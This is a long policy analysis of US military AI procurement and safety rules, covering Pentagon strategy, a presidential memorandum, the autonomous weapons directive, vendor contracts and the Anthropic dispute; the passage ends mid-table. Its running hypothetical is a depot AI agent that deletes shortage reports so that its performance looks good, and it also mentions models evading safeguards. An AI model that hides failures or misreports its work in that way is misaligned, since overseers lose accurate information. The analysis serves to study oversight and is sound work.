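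Managers also have their own incentives to deploy AI quickly. Under the strategy, a primary criterion for buying models is that the department can deploy the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. Officials report every month on how fast their flagship projects deploy AI, and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and its impact on the mission. These incentives are close to the speed bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A good measure of mission impact would pick up some failures that a measure of usage would miss, such as ten thousand unwanted pumps that do nothing for the mission.

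The strategy's approach to faults is to find them while systems are in use. It calls for rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement", with operators' feedback arriving within days. That is a reasonable way to deal with errors that operators can see, such as the pump order, which they would notice when the lorries arrived. But an agent that had learned to delete shortage reports might produce excellent feedback for months, because the depots would appear to have no shortages.

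The strategy also addresses which requests a model will carry out. It calls for "any lawful use" contract language, which removes use restrictions, and it bars models with ideological "tuning". Officials have 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, but the strategy sets no comparable deadline for measuring alignment.

### What the presidential memorandum adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, replaced a Biden administration memorandum and applies to the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. It has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires all AI that these bodies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

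The definitions are better than the January strategy would suggest. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness extends this to conditions the designers didn't intend. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct the system's operation. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, which is recognisably about alignment. All four would apply to the depot agent even if no enemy were interfering with it. For example, the agent isn't robust if it treats blanks as zeros, and it is poorly steered if it deletes reports to please its developers.

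*AI security* has a separate, narrower definition, which is the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. These traditional aims of computer security mean keeping secrets in, keeping unauthorised changes out, and keeping the system running. Accidents can threaten any of them. But when the depot agent orders the pumps, it may leak nothing, and it is unaltered and running normally, so this definition may not cover the order.

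The narrower definition shapes some of the work that follows. Within 120 days, by early October 2026, officials had to draft a joint strategy for "AI risk management and assurance". Its stated aim is confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its product is a set of baseline security practices, although its title sounds broad enough to cover both kinds of danger. Standard methods for test and evaluation were due on the same date, and these could cover internal failures. Agencies must also give priority to research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but this has no deadline. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include both malfunctions and attacks, but doesn't use the term again in the public text.

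The assurance pillar also covers risks from suppliers. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that can switch off a model in wartime is a weakness, whatever its motives. The requirement came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

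The two bans could help or harm internal safety. The ban on unannounced changes is useful because it would stop a supplier from replacing the depot agent's model overnight. The ban on disabling is riskier. Suppose the supplier learns from another customer that its newest version deletes shortage reports. Switching that version off everywhere would protect the depots within minutes, but under the memorandum the supplier would have to warn the government and wait for an official to act. It is unclear whether the government could approve such a switch in advance, since the wording on knowledge and approval may apply only to changes. A government-controlled stop function would satisfy the memorandum, and controllability seems to require one, but someone on the government's side would have to know when to use it.

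Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum puts speed ahead of caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC took the same view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and dismissed the passages on constitutional rights as lip service. Others think the memorandum combines speed with assurance. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes an effort to speed up adoption while hardening systems against foreign theft and manipulation. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

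The second reading is right that the memorandum is about more than speed, but the assurance Government Executive describes is only against foreigners. The memorandum also covers internal qualities of AI systems, such as steerability, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. Until the test methods exist, however, a contracting officer has no agreed way to show that a supplier's agent is insufficiently steerable.

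### The rule for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had detailed written internal safeguards for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when it first issued Directive 3000.09. According to the FAS, a research group that follows government secrecy, the directive was meant from the start to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack.

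The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, along with some less autonomous ones. Its definition of failure includes both accidental causes, such as human error, malfunctions and coding errors, and hostile ones, such as cyber attacks, jamming and decoys. The test of success is whether the weapon avoids attacking things it should not, largely regardless of whether an enemy or a programmer caused the failure.

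A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. The weapon must leave commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. If it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or request operator input. Engineers then test it under realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Before the weapon goes into service, the vice chairman and two under secretaries review it again. They must verify that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Later changes require more tests, and a substantial change to the algorithms requires a new review.

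The directive also explicitly applies the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, to these weapons. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk. Most safety engineers would be familiar with this test.

This rule treats internal failures as seriously as external ones, even though the sponsor that wrote it exists to fight enemies. So the simple version of the hypothesis, that fear of an enemy leads a sponsor to leave internal safeguards out of its requirements, cannot be right for weapons.

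However, the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything else that isn't a weapon system, so it would not cover the depot agent. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that chooses targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive mostly does not apply to the most advanced commercial models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of them within an autonomous weapon. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon wants to give them to three million military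 and civilian staff.

Some weapons the directive covers are exempt from its senior reviews, including those that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, though they still need testing. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress tightened the waiver rules in the fiscal 2026 act with a section on *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

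Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the reviews work. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process. Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming." The public text would be the same whether the reviewers had stopped several dangerous weapons or approved everything that reached them. Every rule described here, including the security rules, works as a safeguard only if someone has the staff to run the tests and the authority to refuse a system that fails. The texts can therefore show what a sponsor chose to require, but not which dangers it has reduced.

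The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, until 3 September 2026, so it should have changed by now. The memorandum also ordered a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department in a June letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also argued that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead American forces to lose access to bases or airspace abroad, which would give a foreign adversary a reason to provoke one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. If so, spending on good internal safeguards also helps protect against external adversaries.

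The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without announcing it. Until a text is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the update will keep the tests and reviews or cover the agents the directive now leaves out.

### When the insider is the model

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill now before the Senate, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department who can access their model weights, how they protect them and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged anything. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded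 its safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions".

A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material weakness in a model or worrying conduct. It would also have to certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate.

The bill's two sponsors describe it differently. Banks told Vincent that adversaries are trying to steal American technology and that the bill would help stop insider threats. In a Fox television appearance, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he linked it to concerns about Chinese nationals working for AI companies. Gillibrand spoke of powerful AI going into use "without commonsense guardrails". The security label may well allow both senators to support the same text. If that is how internal safeguards get through Congress, a dominant threat model can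 help such safeguards pass as well as displace them.

Treating AI failures as a national security matter could leave some of them unreported. The regulations would be meant to protect the department from counterintelligence, security and other national security risks that arise from contractors' security practices. A model that evades its restrictions looks like a security breach, so it fits that purpose. A depot agent that misreads a blank field looks more like a clerical error, and a contractor could honestly decide that there was nothing to report. Contractors would also only have to report failures, not test for them, though their reports might reveal a pattern across several companies that no single buyer could see.

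The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October 2026. A related amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence act, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, called for voluntary guidance on insider threats, espionage and other "personnel-related" risks, so the insiders it covered were people. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which it placed under cybersecurity, and a separate framework for deploying models rapidly. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) shows that a Senate panel had approved its own provisions by July. These were committee texts and amendments, any of which could change or be dropped before a final act.

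### Sorting the hazards

The table sorts the hazards by whether they could happen without an enemy acting, the same test used for the depot agent. The last column shows how each text would make someone deal with the hazard.

| Text | Hazard | Kind | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, extraction, serialization and supply-chain attacks | External | Department-wide policy, due June 2026 |
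| Section 1512 | Data leakage | Both | The same policy |
| Section 1513 | Theft, tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts | External | Contractor rules, no date |
| Section 1513 | Insider threats, accidental exposure | Both | Contractor rules, no date |
| Section 1533 | Poor performance | Internal | Assessment of major systems by January 2028 |
| Section 1535 | Adversaries' advanced AI | External | Report, due January 2027 |
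| Section 1535 | Loss of human judgment or override | Internal | The same report |
| Department of War strategy | Moving too slowly in a race with adversaries | External | Speed targets and monthly reports |
| Department of War strategy | "Imperfect alignment" | Probably internal | None |
| Department of War strategy | Ideological tuning | Internal | Benchmarks within 90 days |
| White House memorandum | Theft, including copying a model from its answers | External | Partnerships with AI companies, due October 2026 |
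| White House memorandum | Disablement by an adversary or supplier | External | Contract clauses or other means |
| White House memorandum | Unannounced changes to a system | Both | Contract clauses or other means |
| White House memorandum | Unreliable, fragile, unsteerable or uncontrollable systems | Mostly internal | Test methods, due October 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human error, malfunctions, coding errors | Internal | Testing, and two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons |
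| Directive 3000.09 | Cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys | External | The same tests and reviews |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Stolen weights, sabotage | External | Report within 72 hours, if enacted |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Evaded safeguards, unprompted actions | Internal | Report within seven days, if enacted |

Some of these labels are debatable. A supplier that switches off its own model is hardly a hostile outsider in the usual sense. The insider threats in the second security section might one day include an AI agent, though the wording about the workforce suggests that the section refers to people.

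Internal hazards appear in most of the texts, so the prediction is wrong if it means that enemy-focused sponsors leave them out. It is more accurate if it means that the rules address internal hazards less forcefully. Outside weapons, the rules name external hazards by technique, such as "prompt injection", and internal ones by quality, such as "reliable". An engineer knows roughly how to test for prompt injection because the name describes an attack, but can't test whether a system is reliable until someone lists the tasks, the conditions and the tolerable number of errors. Poor measurement explains this difference at least as well as fear of enemies does.

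Ease of measurement explains the directive less well. Unintended engagements by a weapon that does not exist yet are hard to measure, but the Pentagon wrote tests and reviews for them anyway. Perhaps it did so because everyone can picture a missile hitting the wrong ship, and because the armed forces already had a long tradition of weapon safety. Failures in office software are harder to picture and have no such tradition behind them. If so, whether an internal hazard gets a strong rule depends more on how vivid and deadly it is than on whether an enemy is involved.

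### Buyers without an enemy

If the focus on enemies explains the weaker rules for ordinary military AI, civilian agencies should have stronger ones, and in one important respect they do. Memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it doesn't comply. These internal safeguards cover ordinary software as well as machines that can kill.

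The same administration was responsible for both sets of rules, so a change of government can't explain why the civilian memo starts from harm to the public while the military strategy starts from a race. The gap might narrow, because the White House memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems by early September 2026 and required it to be as consistent with M-25-21 as possible "to the extent appropriate".

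Civilian rules are weaker on contracts. M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 companion memo on buying AI, encourages but does not require agencies to test AI before they buy it. A civilian version of the depot agent would probably not count as high-impact either, unless a parts shortage put someone in danger. The civilian rules can therefore also miss a problem with fuel pumps, even when no adversary caused it.

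Standard contract language shows a similar pattern. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a clause the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted for its AI contracts, defines "American AI systems". GSA revised the draft after criticism. EPIC (2026) credits the new version with dropping a demand that models produce outputs for "all lawful purposes" and adding protection for government data, privacy and confidentiality. These changes improve use terms and data protection, not failure testing. The Department of the Interior's policy on buying AI (2026) does address a hazard that involves no enemy, since it warns staff about vendors who use AI without being asked to.

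The best evidence that contracts can govern a model's behaviour comes from procurement rules that serve a political priority. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed agencies to include these principles in every new solicitation for a large language model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance exempts national security systems and mostly requires vendors to explain how they built and trained their models.

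In October 2026, the Pentagon issued a memo that gave buyers three templates: a form for choosing what the vendor must disclose, wording for the solicitation, and wording for the contract (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

This requirement concerns how a model behaves when it is working normally, and it involves no foreign enemy. It went from a presidential order to sample contract language in fifteen months. The truth-seeking principle comes close to the depot agent's problem because it requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, as it is when a stock field is blank. An official could use the same three templates to ask how a supplier's agent handles missing records and what tests the supplier has run. The procurement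 system appears able to include such questions if someone senior wants them asked.

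## Pentagon contracts with AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Tillipman describes Anthropic's as an "other transaction" agreement, which lets the two sides set whatever terms they agree on. If the others took the same form, the Pentagon was free to ask all four companies for tests, monitoring and stop functions.

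The text of the contracts stayed secret until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies promised prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

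Much of the text concerns sharing information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on its AI strategy, train its staff, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and to run seminars on responsible use.

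The testing clauses that The Intercept quotes are mostly about making models more useful. The two sides would repeatedly refine the models on real problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This would catch some internal failures, since an agent that misreads blank stock fields would do badly on real stock records. But the quoted clauses don't set a minimum score that the models must reach.

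The security checks are easier to trace, partly because they happened outside these agreements. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit, records that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude gained approval for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified government data. The prototype agreements allow classified briefings, and later amendments covered running the models on classified networks.

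The documents are weak evidence of what the contracts leave out. The Pentagon heavily redacted many pages, including descriptions of products it added as the project grew. Of the contracts for classified networks, it had released only OpenAI's by September. A safeguard that seems to be missing may therefore be in a redacted passage or an unreleased annex. The four agreements are also weaker evidence than four separate decisions would be, because they share much of their wording, which probably came from one template.

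### Vendors forecast their own risks

All four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their own products might pose. According to the contracts, the companies know what is coming next, so they can help the department "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

The quoted text addresses internal failure most clearly here, even though the Pentagon's main job is to fight enemies. The Pentagon asked for this safeguard before any public accident with these systems forced it to, which counts against the prediction that internal safeguards arrive only after harm.

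It is a weak safeguard, though. The exercises concern future models and features more than the prototypes the Pentagon was buying, and the quoted clauses do not require anyone to act on the advice they produce. The depot agent's supplier could warn that a later version might learn to delete shortage reports, and the department could install that version anyway. Military planners ordinarily use the phrase "strategic surprise" about enemies, so the danger may have entered the contract because someone described it in terms the sponsor already cared about.

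Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products' risks. Khlaaf thinks the companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and dwell on arms races and speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf prefers independent assessment and points to cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

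Suppliers have a conflict of interest, since one that forecasts serious trouble may lose the next sale. But the network break-ins became known because the two companies disclosed them, which suggests that suppliers see some failures first. A buyer would do best to require forecasts from suppliers and pay someone else to check them.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

Commercial language models refuse some requests. ChatGPT, for example, will not help a member of the public choose targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one of the released documents, a modification of OpenAI's agreement, described "mission models" for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a list of OpenAI's required deliverables, under a heading on testing, evaluating and refining those models.

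OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was the final text. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed agreement did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with the company.

There is some evidence against the denials. The news site had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026 both parties signed a paper recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the news site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard this, and days later said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The Pentagon's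 denial could still be true if the document was an earlier contract that is no longer active, but OpenAI's could not, because OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. The next version, from 27 February, has the same heading on testing, but all the text beneath it is redacted.

In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the wording. Its motive was reasonable, because a model that refuses to discuss targets is of little use to people whose lawful job is choosing them. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. That may go too far, since a model that seldom refuses can still run with limited access and close monitoring.

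Most refusals enforce use restrictions, so reducing them mostly gives the customer more freedom. But some refusals are internal safeguards. If the depot agent declined to place an order until a person had checked a blank stock field, a simple count would include that as one more refusal. Refusals are also much easier to count than requests the model carried out but should have questioned. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a supplier rewarded only for reducing refusals will put less effort into making the AI question such requests.

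### The dispute with Anthropic

When the prototype agreements were signed, defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for about a year. The California court describes three layers of protection in the commercial version: training that makes the model follow human intentions, monitoring that can sometimes step in when it detects harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had much weaker monitoring, which only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. Its usage policy was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

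Both bans restricted use, but Anthropic had different reasons for each. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be very serious, so it tried to address this risk of internal failure by forbidding the use. Its case against surveillance was mostly about rights, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared an internal failure in which Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

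In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and kept these two. In January, the new AI strategy made "any lawful use" the standard for every contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

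Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The designation formally took effect on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the talks for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

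Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for appeals. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital technology during a war.

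The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

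On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude.

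### How control over a model became a security threat

The law that Lin applied defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. Applying the law to Anthropic meant treating an American supplier in a contract dispute as an adversary.

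Michael made that case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the company's risk level had risen during the negotiations because Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law and then became hostile in the press.

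The evidence before Lin did not support the fear that Anthropic could control its models remotely. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It backed away from its claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

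The law at issue in the D.C. Circuit case is broader, because it covers "any person" who may manipulate a product's design or operation so as to deny its use. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude before delivery, and that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. In one example from the California record, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then helped fix the problem.

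CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something, neither of which requires bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the law's history concerns different threats from the one in this case.

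If motive is irrelevant, the ruling could apply to internal safeguards as well as use restrictions. For example, if the depot agent's supplier trains it to stop when too many stock fields are blank, and a commander wants the parts ordered anyway, the supplier has designed a product that denies a function. The department would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no milder measure was available, and it would have little reason to exclude a supplier over a safeguard it wanted. The more likely effect is that suppliers will leave out safeguards that nobody has ordered.

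Michael's memo is also some evidence that a sponsor's threat model can change how it treats an internal danger. The memo warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A supplier could cause this by mistake, and the normal remedy is to test each new version. The Pentagon already did this, but officials still used the danger as a reason to remove Anthropic, and the Pentagon's record does not explain why the tests would miss drift or hidden bias.

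However, something other than fear of foreign attack may have motivated the officials. If Lin is right, they wanted to make an example of a critic and used a security law because it was powerful. On the D.C. Circuit's account, they wanted a contract term.

### OpenAI's terms and the May agreements

OpenAI signed its own deal for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced the designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal rushed. The company published some of the terms, and *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length.

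The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. In March, the parties added a ban on "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. All three terms govern use, and the second depends on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, but thezvi reports that most lawyers who have examined the language disagree. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may not cover surveillance data that the model produces incidentally during another task.

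Another published term, an internal safeguard, requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before deployment. It adds little because it restates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

What OpenAI calls its "safety stack" is the set of filters, monitoring and access controls around the model. The company says it will keep control of the stack, run the models only in the cloud, and keep staff with security clearances involved. The stack enforces use restrictions, but its filters and monitoring could also catch a malfunctioning model. Tillipman thinks it may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because it can prevent harm in real time, but notes that the published terms do not settle whether the stack or the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails if the stack blocks a lawful request. The January strategy also instructs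 officials to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military use.

The Pentagon completely redacted the "System Oversight" section in its released version of the deal. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but the contracts most likely to contain one were not yet public.

In May 2026, the Pentagon made further agreements for "lawful operational use". This phrase, like OpenAI's wording, defines permitted uses by reference to the law. It does not address whether anyone tests a system or can stop it, though the agreements may contain internal safeguards that do. OpenAI's published terms are more specific and mention particular uses and some testing.

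According to thezvi, during its failed negotiations with Anthropic, the Pentagon offered to ensure human oversight and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers saw "as appropriate" as a loophole. The phrase would let the department decide that no stop function was appropriate, though a commander might have a good reason to want flexibility, since an enemy could also try to use the override.

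| Term | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk forecasting by vendors | All four 2025 agreements | Internal safeguard, advice only |
| "Minimal refusal rates" | Disputed OpenAI document | Loosens use restrictions, and may weaken an internal safeguard |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic's usage policy | Use restriction |
| No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic's usage policy | Use restriction, partly for an internal reason |
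| Ability to override or disable "as appropriate" | Wording the Pentagon offered Anthropic | Internal safeguard, optional |
| "All lawful purposes" | OpenAI's published terms | Removes use restrictions beyond the law |
| Human control of autonomous weapons where policy requires it | OpenAI's published terms | Use restriction that policy can change |
| Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | OpenAI's published terms | Internal safeguard, restating a directive |
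| Filters and monitoring under OpenAI's control | OpenAI's description of the deal | Both a use restriction and an internal safeguard |
| "System Oversight" | OpenAI's February amendment | Unknown |
| "Lawful operational use" | May 2026 agreements | Sets permitted uses |

### Who should hold the safeguards

The government's first argument is about command authority. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations, and the law limits what they may order. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation gains some control over military decisions without the same accountability. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. Few commanders would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Khlaaf, who does not side with the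 Pentagon here, also worries that private companies make decisions about warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

The government also wants dependable supply. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the label. A model that unexpectedly refuses a soldier's lawful request has failed that soldier, even if no enemy has acted. The demand for fewer refusals is therefore partly a demand for reliability, which is also an aim of internal safeguards.

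Critics answer that a vendor's safeguards disappear when the buyer makes the vendor give them up, and that the vendor may understand the dangers better than the buyer does. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Legal remedies can't replace a control that works immediately because, as Tillipman explains, a contractor under the ordinary procurement rules usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. Even withdrawing the product might not work, because officials reportedly planned to use government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

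In a court brief, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations argue that the ruling threatens all defence contractors and would let this or any later administration punish a company that falls out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). A company that expects such treatment might drop an unpopular safeguard before anyone asks. Competition adds to the pressure. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

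The government's arguments are good reasons to stop buying from Anthropic but weaker reasons for the designation, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the department could have ended the contract or invited new bids.

The critics have a stronger case on technical controls than on contractual bans. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. If a vendor cannot check compliance with a ban, the ban depends on the customer's honesty and offers little protection from a malfunction that neither party has noticed.

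Tillipman and Rosen both think contracts are the wrong place to settle these questions. Tillipman calls the current system "regulation by contract". Its rules bind only the parties that sign, no legislature debates them, and a company can renegotiate them within days, as OpenAI did after a public backlash. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide instead.

That would make limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons more secure, but it would not by itself produce internal safeguards. If vendors lose their controls, or could never observe the running system, catching malfunctions falls mainly to the Pentagon's own testers. The California court found that evaluators already give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and with set baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, so they would continue even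 if the company lost its own safeguards.

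## Defence research programmes and test offices

Pentagon testers can catch a malfunctioning model only if they have methods that work and enough people to use them. Many of the methods come from DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA. A Pentagon office oversees tests of the department's systems in realistic conditions. If fear of enemies crowds out internal safeguards, the effect should show in what DARPA and IARPA study and how many testers the Pentagon employs.

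### Six programmes

The table sorts six programmes by whether the danger would exist if no enemy acted.

| Programme | Funder | Began | Danger | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | Learning machines that become unsafe after they enter service | Internal |
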